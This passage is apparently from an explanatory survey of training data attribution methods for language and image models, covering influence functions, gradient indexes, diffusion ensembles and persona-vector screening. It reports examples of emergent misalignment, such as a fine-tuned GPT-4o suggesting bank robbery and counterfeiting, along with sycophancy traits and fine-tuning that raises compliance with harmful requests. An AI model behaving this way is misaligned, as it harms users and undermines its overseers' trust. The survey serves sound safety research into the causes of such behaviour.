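Shortlisting may work better for images. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses nearest neighbours to choose candidates when collecting data to train a fast attribution model, and reports no significant loss of performance from doing so.

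A shortlist may be enough for a developer who wants a few influential examples to read, but not for one who wants to remove every cause of a behaviour, because it drops the examples that look least like the query. It would probably have dropped the story of the man dying of thirst, which Grosse and colleagues found for a query about AI shutdown, before their influence function could score it. An encoder trained to copy gradient rankings, like the one Kachler and colleagues built, might make a better first stage.

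### Refusals and knowledge cut-off dates

Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 sets of nearest neighbours to see what the methods were matching. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates. Raw gradients, last-token hidden states and one of the embedding models often grouped examples that don't teach the model to solve a task. Some neighbourhoods contained both safety refusals and statements about when the model's training data ends, although the two share no topic.

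This matters when a safety auditor uses a refusal as the query to find the data that taught the model to refuse. If she counts all the neighbours as safety data, she will overestimate how much of it there is. If she deletes them, she may also change what the model says about the limits of its knowledge. The statements about its knowledge cut-off may still have influenced the refusals, because both kinds of example teach the model to give a set reply about itself. She would have to retrain the model without those statements to find out.

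Hidden-state similarity's success at finding planted harmful examples doesn't settle this, because the harmless data in those tests consisted of ordinary instructions.

### Different examples with similar effects

Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models, so their results don't show which of two disagreeing methods is right. Both may be, as Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) found in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They fine-tuned BERT on two tasks, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The rankings from hidden-state similarity and from gradients had only a modest correlation. The researchers then removed each method's top 500 examples for a query, retrained, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell:

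| Removed examples chosen by | Positive or negative | Follows or not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Distance between hidden states | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Cosine between hidden states | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Influence function | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.52 | 0.45 |

On the first task, removing the examples chosen by hidden-state distance lowered the probability about as much as removing those chosen by influence functions, even though the two methods ranked the examples differently. If many examples support the same answer, removing either of two different groups may be enough to weaken it. On the second task, influence functions and the gradient dot product did better than hidden-state distance.

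This is evidence that hidden-state similarity can find influential groups, but the conditions favoured it. A classifier's last hidden layer sorts examples largely by class, so the 500 nearest neighbours probably shared the predicted label. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also computed gradients only for the last layer, an approach that performed poorly in the retraining tests by Yeh and colleagues. When they removed only 50 examples on the first task, hidden-state distance did no better than choosing examples at random.

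Rankings can also differ because the models differ. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied data that causes emergent misalignment and found that the most influential examples varied from model to model. Selecting data by estimated influence still raised or lowered the rate of misalignment after retraining, and it worked better than selecting data with a written rubric.

### A controlled test of influence functions

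A stronger test starts with data that is known to matter. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Their test had three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate out the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
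3. Check how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contain the property.

The grammar queries were pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel out everything the two have in common.

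The results varied widely across patterns. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For questions such as "Which girls ran?", and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, the best figures were at most 51%. For reflexives such as "himself", the best was 30%, apart from BM25, which scored 100%. This is probably because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to searching for that word.

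Facts were harder to trace. The researchers counted a sentence as correct only if it named both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. The best methods reached 35% with a model trained on a mixed corpus and 26% with one trained on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia model, 19% of the top results from K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, named both things, and 66% named only one.

It was also hard to tell which sentences had taught the model a fact. The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. When the researchers retrained it without the sentences that named both things in a fact, and without many that named only one, it lost only 261 of those facts. All of these results come from one training run per setting, so random variation could explain some of the differences.

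A low score in this test doesn't prove that the other top results were wrong. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested sentences that influence functions rank highly but that lack the pattern being studied. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and retrained.

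For every pattern and every model, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra fall was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 had less effect. Removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern also had less effect for the five patterns common enough to test.

Many of the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues counted as misses may therefore have been real causes. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The largest drops that Dai and colleagues measured were mostly for patterns the models had not learned well, so the effect may be smaller for well-learned behaviour.

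### Answer format and length

Gradient similarity can reflect the form of an answer more than its content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five question sets in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared gradients across the resulting 35 datasets. Gradients from different tasks in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise, compared with about 0 for the same task in different kinds of format.

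This also affects the data that gradient methods select. When LESS selected training data to improve a multiple-choice exam score, examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common in its selection as in the pool. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may improve the score. But a safety auditor tracing harmful outputs that are all numbered lists could find the data that taught the model to write lists instead of the data that taught it the harmful behavior.

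Response length is another problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that gradient-based risk scores rank very short responses highest, regardless of their effect on safety. A model trained mostly on long responses assigns a low probability to a response ending after a few words, so the loss on that ending is high. A short response has few other tokens to bring the average loss down, so the gradient is large.

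Scaling all gradients to the same length avoids this but can introduce a different bias. When Sindlinger and colleagues scaled their gradients this way, 22% of the top results for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They suggest that scaling gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text.

### Gradient size and fluency in reinforcement learning

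A method can also score well above chance without detecting the behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for exposing this in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten worked examples introduced the link, and some responses containing "QZXBT" then received a bonus reward during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the responses that received the bonus and retraining cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random responses had no effect. The responses with the bonus were therefore a known cause for the attribution methods to find.

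The table gives the percentage of each method's top-ranked responses that had received the bonus, in three runs with different random seeds. The first three methods compare training gradients with the gradient for producing "QZXBT". The fourth ranks steps by the size of their gradient and uses no information about the behaviour.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between gradients | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
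| TRAK-style | 39.9 | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| TracIn | 40.2 | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

Gradient size alone reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat all three targeted methods in two of the runs. This is because the training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards, so a prompt whose responses all get the same reward produces no gradient. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with boosted responses tended to have large gradients. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method was within 3 percentage points of chance. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something, but had not identified which responses taught it "QZXBT".

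This failure was partly due to the setup, in which all the responses in a step shared one gradient. Nautiyal therefore computed gradients for individual responses, newly generated from a saved model. Fluency, the average log-probability that the model gives a response's tokens, was misleading in this test. It separated responses with "QZXBT" from those without it at least as well as any gradient method did. By this point 82% to 93% of the responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual and had a low probability.

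After Nautiyal corrected for fluency, the cosine method ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs. With new responses from the second run's model, the figure fell from 62% to 53%, close to chance. An investigator with only one run and one set of responses could have concluded either that the method beats chance or that it doesn't.

The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens alone were more consistent. In all three runs, they pointed in a similar direction to a target built from places where the model had produced the word itself. They did not match a target built by placing the word at the start of a reply. This adds to the evidence for scoring individual tokens, but "QZXBT" is a single invented word that a text search could find. A behaviour such as flattering the user can be spread across an entire response, with no particular token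 to score.

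## Attribution to an entire training corpus: Steerling-8B and image-model ensembles

Most of the comparisons so far searched between a few hundred and a few million training examples. A pretraining corpus can hold billions of passages, and storing a vector for each takes a lot of space. The table shows the storage needed for 11 billion passages, about the number in the training corpus of Steerling-8B, a language model whose developers built an index of this size. The figures assume two bytes per number in a vector, except for the compressed embedding.

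| Stored for each passage | Size per passage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text embedding of 1,024 numbers, heavily compressed | 64 bytes | 0.7 terabytes |
| Text embedding of 1,024 numbers | 2 kilobytes | 23 terabytes |
| Hidden state of 4,096 numbers | 8 kilobytes | 90 terabytes |
| Gradient compressed to 16,384 numbers | 33 kilobytes | 360 terabytes |
| Full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 gigabytes | 176 million terabytes |

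Producing the vectors also takes a lot of computation. To get hidden states, a developer has to run the model over the whole corpus, which takes about a third as much computation as one training pass. Computing gradients takes about as much as a full training pass.

An exact search compares each query with all 11 billion vectors. An approximate search groups similar vectors into clusters beforehand and checks only the clusters nearest the query, so it is much faster but can miss a close match. Influence functions can use either kind of search, because the part of the formula that involves the query and the Hessian, H⁻¹∇L(q; θ), is a single vector, and scoring a training example takes only the dot product of that vector with the example's gradient.

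In 2023, Grosse and colleagues recomputed training gradients for each search instead of storing them. To save time, they shortlisted passages that share words with the query, which is risky because keyword scores and gradients rank documents so differently. They also processed many queries together, comparing each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. This reduces the computation per query, but each new batch of queries requires computing the gradients again.

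### The 2024 forecast

Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, estimated that attributing the outputs of the largest language models would require about 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of storage for 60 billion training sequences, with 16,384 numbers each. That figure allows one byte per number, so using two bytes would double it. They judged this affordable for a large AI company and expected efficient, accurate attribution for such models in two to five years. They were most uncertain about how much the compression would reduce accuracy.

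The researchers based the estimate on influence functions. Hidden-state similarity would take less compute, but they saw no clear link between similarity and the effect of removing a training example.

Cheng and colleagues also asked which large-scale AI risks attribution could reduce. They expected little effect on social risks such as the spread of false information, because recommendation algorithms and polarised news would keep spreading it. They were more hopeful about technical safety research, where attribution might show whether a model draws on training examples about deception or power-seeking. They compared its potential to that of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its outputs. But attribution would also help companies choose better training data and build more capable models, which could raise large-scale risks in the short to medium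 term. They thought the benefits would probably outweigh the risks in the long run.

This case for attribution depends on how accurate the attribution is. If a lookup returns stories about deception, they may only share a topic with the model's output and not be what caused the model to deceive.

Lack of public access is another obstacle. Cheng and colleagues expected companies to keep these tools in-house, because public results would reveal training data that they want to protect for commercial, legal and privacy reasons. The researchers suggested that a company could return only the name of a source, or let an outside auditor run queries without releasing the whole dataset.

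### Gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model

Two years later, gradient methods could trace the outputs of a model with 70 billion parameters, but only to its fine-tuning data. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) did this by storing gradients more compactly.

The weights in a layer form a matrix, so the layer's gradient is a matrix too. LoGRA, the efficient influence-function method that AirRep competed with, shrinks this matrix with random projections and stores every entry of the result. LoRIF approximates the shrunken matrix as one column multiplied by one row, and stores only those two. For a 256 by 256 matrix, it stores 512 numbers instead of 65,536.

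The approximation is crude, keeping only about 31% to 39% of the gradient's squared length on a 7-billion-parameter model. But it saves enough space that LoRIF can shrink the matrix less beforehand, which improved accuracy more than storing a smaller matrix precisely.

LoRIF also simplifies the Hessian by keeping only the directions in which the training gradients vary most. The full Hessian's size grows with the square of the number of entries kept per layer. For a layer with about 150,000 entries, it would take up more than 80 gigabytes.

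The researchers measured linear datamodeling scores on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They drew 100 random halves of a corpus of 232,585 Wikipedia passages and trained five models from scratch on each half. The time in the table is the total for 487 queries. One GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Storage (GiB) | Search time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
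| Hidden-state similarity | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| LoRIF, smallest version | 0.14 | 4.1 | 2.9 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, largest version | 0.34 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 | 20 hours |

Hidden-state similarity is by far the fastest method, but it is almost useless for predicting how retraining on different data would change the model. The AirRep experiments showed the same for fine-tuning, and these results show it for models trained from scratch. The gradient dot product and LoGRA store the same amount of data per passage and differ mainly in LoGRA's use of the Hessian, which matters a great deal, at least for this small model.

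The LoRIF paper also reports a leave-one-out test on 1,024 passages. The test removed 50 passages one at a time and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects of removal, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA. So the scores are informative about single examples, but the ranking is far from exact.

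For larger models, the team used a version of the TrackStar experiments' one-extra-step test, which favours gradient methods. On OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, the probability of the model's response rose by 0.14% for hidden-state similarity, 0.55% for LoGRA and 0.99% for the larger version of LoRIF. The larger LoRIF index took up 647 GiB, compared with 17 GiB for the hidden states.

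The 70-billion-parameter model was Apertus-70B, which had 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Building its index took up to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, and a batch of 1,000 queries then took 4 to 14 minutes.

These figures allow a rough estimate for pretraining. A corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, cut into passages of 1,024 tokens, has about 670 times as many passages as the OLMo fine-tuning set. At the same rates, indexing it for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 48,000 GPU-hours and 460 terabytes of storage. A batch of 1,000 queries would take three or four days on one machine, or much less if split across many machines. A large company could afford that, as Cheng and colleagues predicted. No one knows whether the scores would still be accurate, and the LoRIF team leaves pretraining corpora to future work.

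### How Steerling-8B finds similar training text

Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers designed it to make its outputs easier to explain. For any stretch of output, a user can see which words in the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training passages are most similar.

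The concepts are part of the model's own calculation. Steerling's final hidden state is a sum of concept vectors and a remainder, so the contribution of each concept to a token's score is exact. The training passages come from a separate lookup, which works like this:

1. Before training Steerling, the developers cut the corpus into about 11 billion passages. A separate embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters labeled the concepts in each passage, and the developers saved the 1,024-number vector it computed along the way.
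2. They compressed each vector to 64 bytes and grouped the vectors into clusters. The resulting index takes up 808 gigabytes.
3. To trace an output, they split it into passages, run each one through Steerling and average its hidden states over the tokens. This gives a vector of 4,096 numbers.
4. A small network with about 15 million parameters converts this vector into 1,024 numbers, so that it can be compared with the vectors in the index.
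5. The search checks the nearest clusters and returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity. The user can then look up their web addresses.

The compression method, product quantization, cuts a vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the closest entry in a short list of standard pieces. For instance, a vector of 1,024 numbers can be cut into 64 pieces of 16 numbers each. If each piece has a list of 256 entries, its index fits in one byte, so the compressed vector takes up 64 bytes.

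Madsen and colleagues say that the lookup finds similar text and does not measure causation. They rejected influence functions because inverting the Hessian would be intractable at this scale. But they also call the lookup a scalable proxy for influence, and it is a useful proxy only if similar passages tend to be influential. Hidden-state similarity scored 0.01 on GPT-2 small, which is a reason to doubt that they do, although that test used last-token hidden states and a much smaller model.

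### An index built by a different model

Madsen and colleagues say that the similarity scores should reflect how Steerling itself represents text, rather than a measure imposed from outside. They note that this holds automatically if the vectors being compared come from the same encoder that makes the model's predictions. Steerling's lookup does not meet this condition, because the vectors in its index come from the separate embedding model.

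The small conversion network is supposed to bridge the gap. Its training loss for a passage is

1 − cos(ê, e)

where ê is the network's output and e is the embedding model's own vector for the same passage. If the network did this perfectly, ê would always point in the same direction as e. The lookup would then return exactly what the embedding model would have found from the text of the output, without using Steerling at all. A completely different language model that wrote the same sentence would get the same list of sources. The better the conversion works, the less the results can reveal about Steerling in particular.

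Steerling learned its concepts from labels that the embedding model helped produce, so its hidden states probably carry some of the same information as the embeddings. This should make the conversion easier, but passages that are close together in one model's representations could still be far apart in the other's.

In practice, the lookup resembles a search with a separate text-embedding model. Like Gecko in the fact-tracing experiments on C4, it might be useful for checking claims but poor at finding the training data that caused an output.

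Indexing the corpus with Steerling's own hidden states would meet the standard. Compressed at the same rate, they would take up only about 2.8 terabytes. The main burden would be the compute needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus again, whereas the embedding model's vectors were already available from the labeling.

To test the index, Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 passages already in it. The original passage appeared in the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows compression and approximate search lose little, at least when an exact match exists. The test doesn't cover the conversion from Steerling's hidden states, or whether the passages found for a new output are relevant or influential.

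The index may also contain text that Steerling wasn't trained on. Madsen and colleagues describe the indexed corpus as about 1.5 trillion tokens, but pretraining used 1.2 trillion, and a later stage used another 150 billion from a different mixture. The difference could come from counting tokens in different ways. If it doesn't, some of the passages the lookup returns can't have influenced the model.

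A developer can still correct Steerling's behaviour without knowing which data caused it. Madsen and colleagues propose identifying the concepts behind a bad output, reading similar training passages, and strengthening or weakening a concept while the model runs. The correction acts on the concept vectors, so it would work the same way if the retrieved passages had not influenced the output.

### Removing an image without retraining

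Researchers can remove training examples from an image generator exactly, even when its dataset is fairly large. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a study of this in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the experiments.

The study used diffusion models, which start with an image of random noise and remove the noise in small steps. The starting noise determines the final picture, so running two models on the same noise shows how differences in their training change the result.

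Dai and Gifford built a "diffusion ensemble" of many models, each trained on a different part of the data. At each step of generating an image, the ensemble averages its models' noise predictions. To see what it would have produced without a certain training image, they switch off every model trained on that image and generate the output again from the same noise.

This works only if the remaining models have seen all the other images. In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023), which introduced an early version of the method, each image goes to a different combination of models. Here is how it would work with six images and four models, where each image goes to two models:

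| Model | Trained on |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Switching off models 1 and 2 removes A, because models 3 and 4 were not trained on it. Every other image was used to train at least one of the two remaining models. Any of the six images can be removed in the same way. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of models, so 20 models with ten per image would be enough to give 184,756 images a different combination each. To test the removal of a whole group, such as all the work of one artist, the researchers give every image in the group the same combination.

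The removal is exact, meaning no trace of A is left. It also adds no random variation from retraining, because the remaining models are unchanged. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* found that such variation often hides the influence of a single example, so avoiding it is a major advantage.

But switching off models shrinks the ensemble, and the other images no longer have equal weight. In the example above, both remaining models were trained on F, but B, C, D and E were each used to train only one. Dai and Gifford proved in 2023 that keeping the weights equal would take about as many models as there are images.

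These side effects were large in an early test with seven models and handwritten digits. Removing all the training images of the digit the ensemble had drawn changed the digit 93% of the time. Removing a different digit's images still changed the drawn digit 43% of the time, and Dai and Gifford could not tell how much of that was due to the smaller ensemble.

### Attribution decay

For the 2026 study, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, including photographs of faces and works of art. They compared the ensembles with 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data. The two kinds of model generated images of about equal quality by standard measures, although the ensembles did badly on small datasets and improved faster than the ordinary models as the data grew.

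For each generated image x, they produced every alternative version x₋ᵢ, where i is the image or group they removed. They then measured the distance between x and the version that differed most:

radius(x) = maxᵢ d(x, x₋ᵢ)

The radius is the largest change to the picture that removing any single item could cause. It shrank as the dataset grew, following an inverse power law. It was roughly proportional to n⁻ᵃ, where n is the number of images in the dataset and a is a positive constant. If a were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much data would make the radius ten times smaller.

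In large datasets, Dai and Gifford could often remove any one image, all of an artist's images or all the photographs of a person without changing the generated image. They call this attribution decay. In one example from Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), the training set contained public-domain art by 744 artists. The researchers show a generated image next to the versions made without each artist's work in turn.

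Removing the same fraction of the data each time did not eliminate the decay, so it can't be due only to one image making up a smaller share of a larger dataset. The decay also appeared with four measures of distance, and in models that generate images from text prompts.

The side effects of switching off models probably don't explain the result either. They add changes unrelated to the removed image, which should make its influence look larger. They could still exaggerate the trend if they were worse for small datasets. To check, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models at small scale and found the same decay. This is important evidence for ordinary image generators, which have no parts to switch off, but it doesn't cover the largest datasets.

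### No source or no necessary source

Dai and Gifford argue that if removing any one item leaves the image unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the image to any of them. The experiments show that no single item was necessary, but the items could still have influenced the image together.

An image could depend heavily on a hundred paintings by different artists in one style, and leaving out one artist at a time would never reveal this. Similarly, if a motion passes by 60 votes to 40, changing any one vote would leave the result the same, but removing 30 of the votes in favour would reverse it. The duplicate documents in the three-document example are the simplest case of this problem.

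Dai accepts part of this point. In an interview for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), he said that a model trained without any of David Hockney's work might still produce something like his painting *A Bigger Splash* if the training data contained traces of it, such as parodies or photographs that show it in the background. He also said that removing every artwork would leave no model at all.

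Removing the parodies and photographs together with the original would therefore be a better test of whether the painting was a source. *GUDA* describes a way to run such group tests on an ordinary diffusion model with less compute. It estimates the effect of leaving out a whole group, such as an artistic style, by briefly training the finished model to forget that group. The result is an approximation. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, say that existing attribution methods are still too unreliable for real-world use.

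The researcher also has to choose which group to remove, because a dataset of 160,000 images has far too many possible groups to test them all. Similarity search could help by collecting copies, parodies and other close relatives of an image, which the researcher could then remove together. The removal test would still be needed to show whether that group mattered.

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) relies on similarity alone. It scores training images by how closely small patches of them match patches of the generated image. There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. If a diffusion model fitted its training data perfectly, its best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image y would be a weighted average of the training images xᵢ:

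guess(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the amount of noise. Training images closer to y get more weight, so in this idealised model similarity determines influence. As the noise disappears, almost all the weight goes to a single image, and the model copies it. Without that image, the model would produce a different one. Attribution decay shows that models trained on large datasets usually don't behave this way, so a close match is weak evidence that a particular image was needed.

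### Whether text behaves the same way

MIT describes attribution decay in language models as an open question. There is reason to expect something similar, since web text repeats the same facts and phrases in many places, and mT5 kept most of its correct answers when Yu and colleagues removed the sentences stating them.

But some text has only one source, such as a phone number that appears on a single web page. A model that gives the number correctly almost certainly needed that page. Image models can also reproduce individual works when a prompt asks for them. Decay therefore describes typical outputs and doesn't rule out individual cases of copying.

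LoRIF's developers provide some evidence that small groups of passages can matter for text models. For each of ten queries, they removed the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked highest, about one in every 1,800, and retrained GPT-2 small. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, rose by 0.87 on average. When they removed the 128 lowest-ranked passages instead, it fell by 0.07. The corpus had about 120 million tokens, and the effect might be much smaller in a corpus of a trillion.

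An unchanged output is also harder to define for text than for images, since a slightly different image is still nearly the same image. A language model picks one token at a time, so a small change in probabilities usually leaves the text unchanged but occasionally changes a word and everything after it. A fair test would have to compare the probabilities as well as the text, or check whether the meaning had changed.

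If language models show the same decay, deleting the top few results of a search through a pretraining corpus would rarely remove a harmful behaviour. A developer would need to find and remove whole categories of text. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and each example in them could matter more, so attribution is more likely to identify data worth removing there.

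## Projecting training examples onto a trait direction

A developer who wants to remove a behaviour such as flattery may have many examples of it, but any single example is a poor query for searching the training data. A flattering reply about someone's poem is also about poetry, so a search with it may return training examples about poetry. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions. Asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. When the researchers grouped the training data by theme and used influence functions to find which themes contributed most to this reply, the top themes included legal terms, tax relief and food.

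Reddy and colleagues added up the gradients of many harmful outputs, which makes the incidental words in each output matter less. Another approach is to use a trait direction, a vector in the model's activation space that represents the behaviour itself. When Kowal and colleagues used a direction for "evil" as the query, the top themes were slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The way to use such a direction that takes the least compute is projection, which scores each training example by the dot product of its representation with the direction.

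### Emergent misalignment

Querying with a behaviour is most useful when the harmful outputs look nothing like the data that caused them. One example is emergent misalignment, which Reddy and colleagues studied in their test with insecure code. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure answers to coding tasks.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A nearest-neighbour lookup from that answer would probably not return advice about cars.

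*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives a strict definition. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training subject, the bad answers must also be about something outside that subject, and the change must not simply be a loss of ability. For example, a model that gets sums wrong after training on wrong sums would not count.

*Persona Features* suggests that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make that advice more likely. To test this, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a set of 2.1 million. Researchers call these directions features and work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it most.

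One feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, and it was active in every misaligned model the team examined. Steering GPT-4o with this feature, by adding its direction to the model's hidden states during writing, made the model misaligned. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although tests of the model's answers found no misalignment at that level. Those tests first found mild misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature could therefore serve as an early warning, but the developer has to train the model before measuring the feature's activity.

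### How to extract a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a simpler way to find a trait direction in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It needs a description of the trait but no sparse autoencoder. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

1. Write instructions that tell the model to show the trait, and others that tell it to show the opposite. For "evil", the opposite is "harmless".
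2. Have the model answer a set of questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait.
3. Have an LLM judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail on either.
4. For each remaining answer, average the hidden states at one layer over the answer's tokens.
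5. Average these vectors over all the answers that show the trait, and subtract the average for the answers that show the opposite.

The result is the persona vector. Steering the model with this vector tests whether it affects behaviour, and it does for traits such as evil and sycophancy.

A vector that steers a model well may not rank training data well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors at many points during the pretraining of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. Vectors that far apart could rank the same training set quite differently.

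A persona vector may also capture more than the intended trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal, so a training example's sycophancy score might depend partly on whether its response complies with a request.

### The projection difference

Fine-tuning on a response changes a model little if the model would have written something similar anyway. The persona-vector method therefore compares each training response with the model's own. For a training prompt p with response r, let r′ be the response that the model writes before fine-tuning, and let a(p, r) be the average hidden state over the tokens of r. With v as the trait direction, the projection difference is

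v · [a(p, r) − a(p, r′)]

Suppose one training response has a projection of 3.0 onto the sycophancy direction, and the model's own response to the same prompt has a projection of 2.8, a difference of 0.2. Another training response has a projection of only 1.5, but the model's own response to that prompt has a projection of −1.0, a difference of 2.5. Ranking by projection alone puts the first example higher, although fitting the second would require a much larger change in the model.

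According to Kowal and colleagues, the persona-vector researchers showed that projecting training examples onto a trait direction can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model the trait. Because the method needs only the original model, a developer can use it to screen data before training.

### Screening ordinary instruction data

*DataShield* (2026) applied the same formula to Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data like this can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones but had become more compliant in general.

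They therefore used a compliance direction, which is the average hidden state over responses that comply with 100 harmful requests, minus the average over refusals of the same requests. To avoid generating a response to every training prompt, they replaced the hidden state for the model's own response with the one at the last token of the prompt. Across seven datasets, the average score correlated above 0.9 with GPT-4's ratings of the responses' compliance. This supports the shortcut for whole datasets, but not necessarily for individual examples.

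They then ran two kinds of retraining test. In one, they fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, or 1,000 random ones. In the other, they took 10,000 random examples and removed the highest-scoring 20%. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the DirectHarm4 test set that succeeded. Before fine-tuning, this rate was between 9.5% and 12.8%.

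| Model and data | Random 1,000 | Highest 1,000 | Lowest 1,000 | All 10,000 | Top 20% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 36.8 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 37.0 | 91.0 | 2.0 | 79.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 26.3 | 47.0 | 0.8 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 21.5 | 84.8 | 3.3 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 26.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 26.8 |
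| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 26.8 | 83.5 | 10.2 | 78.5 | 51.3 |

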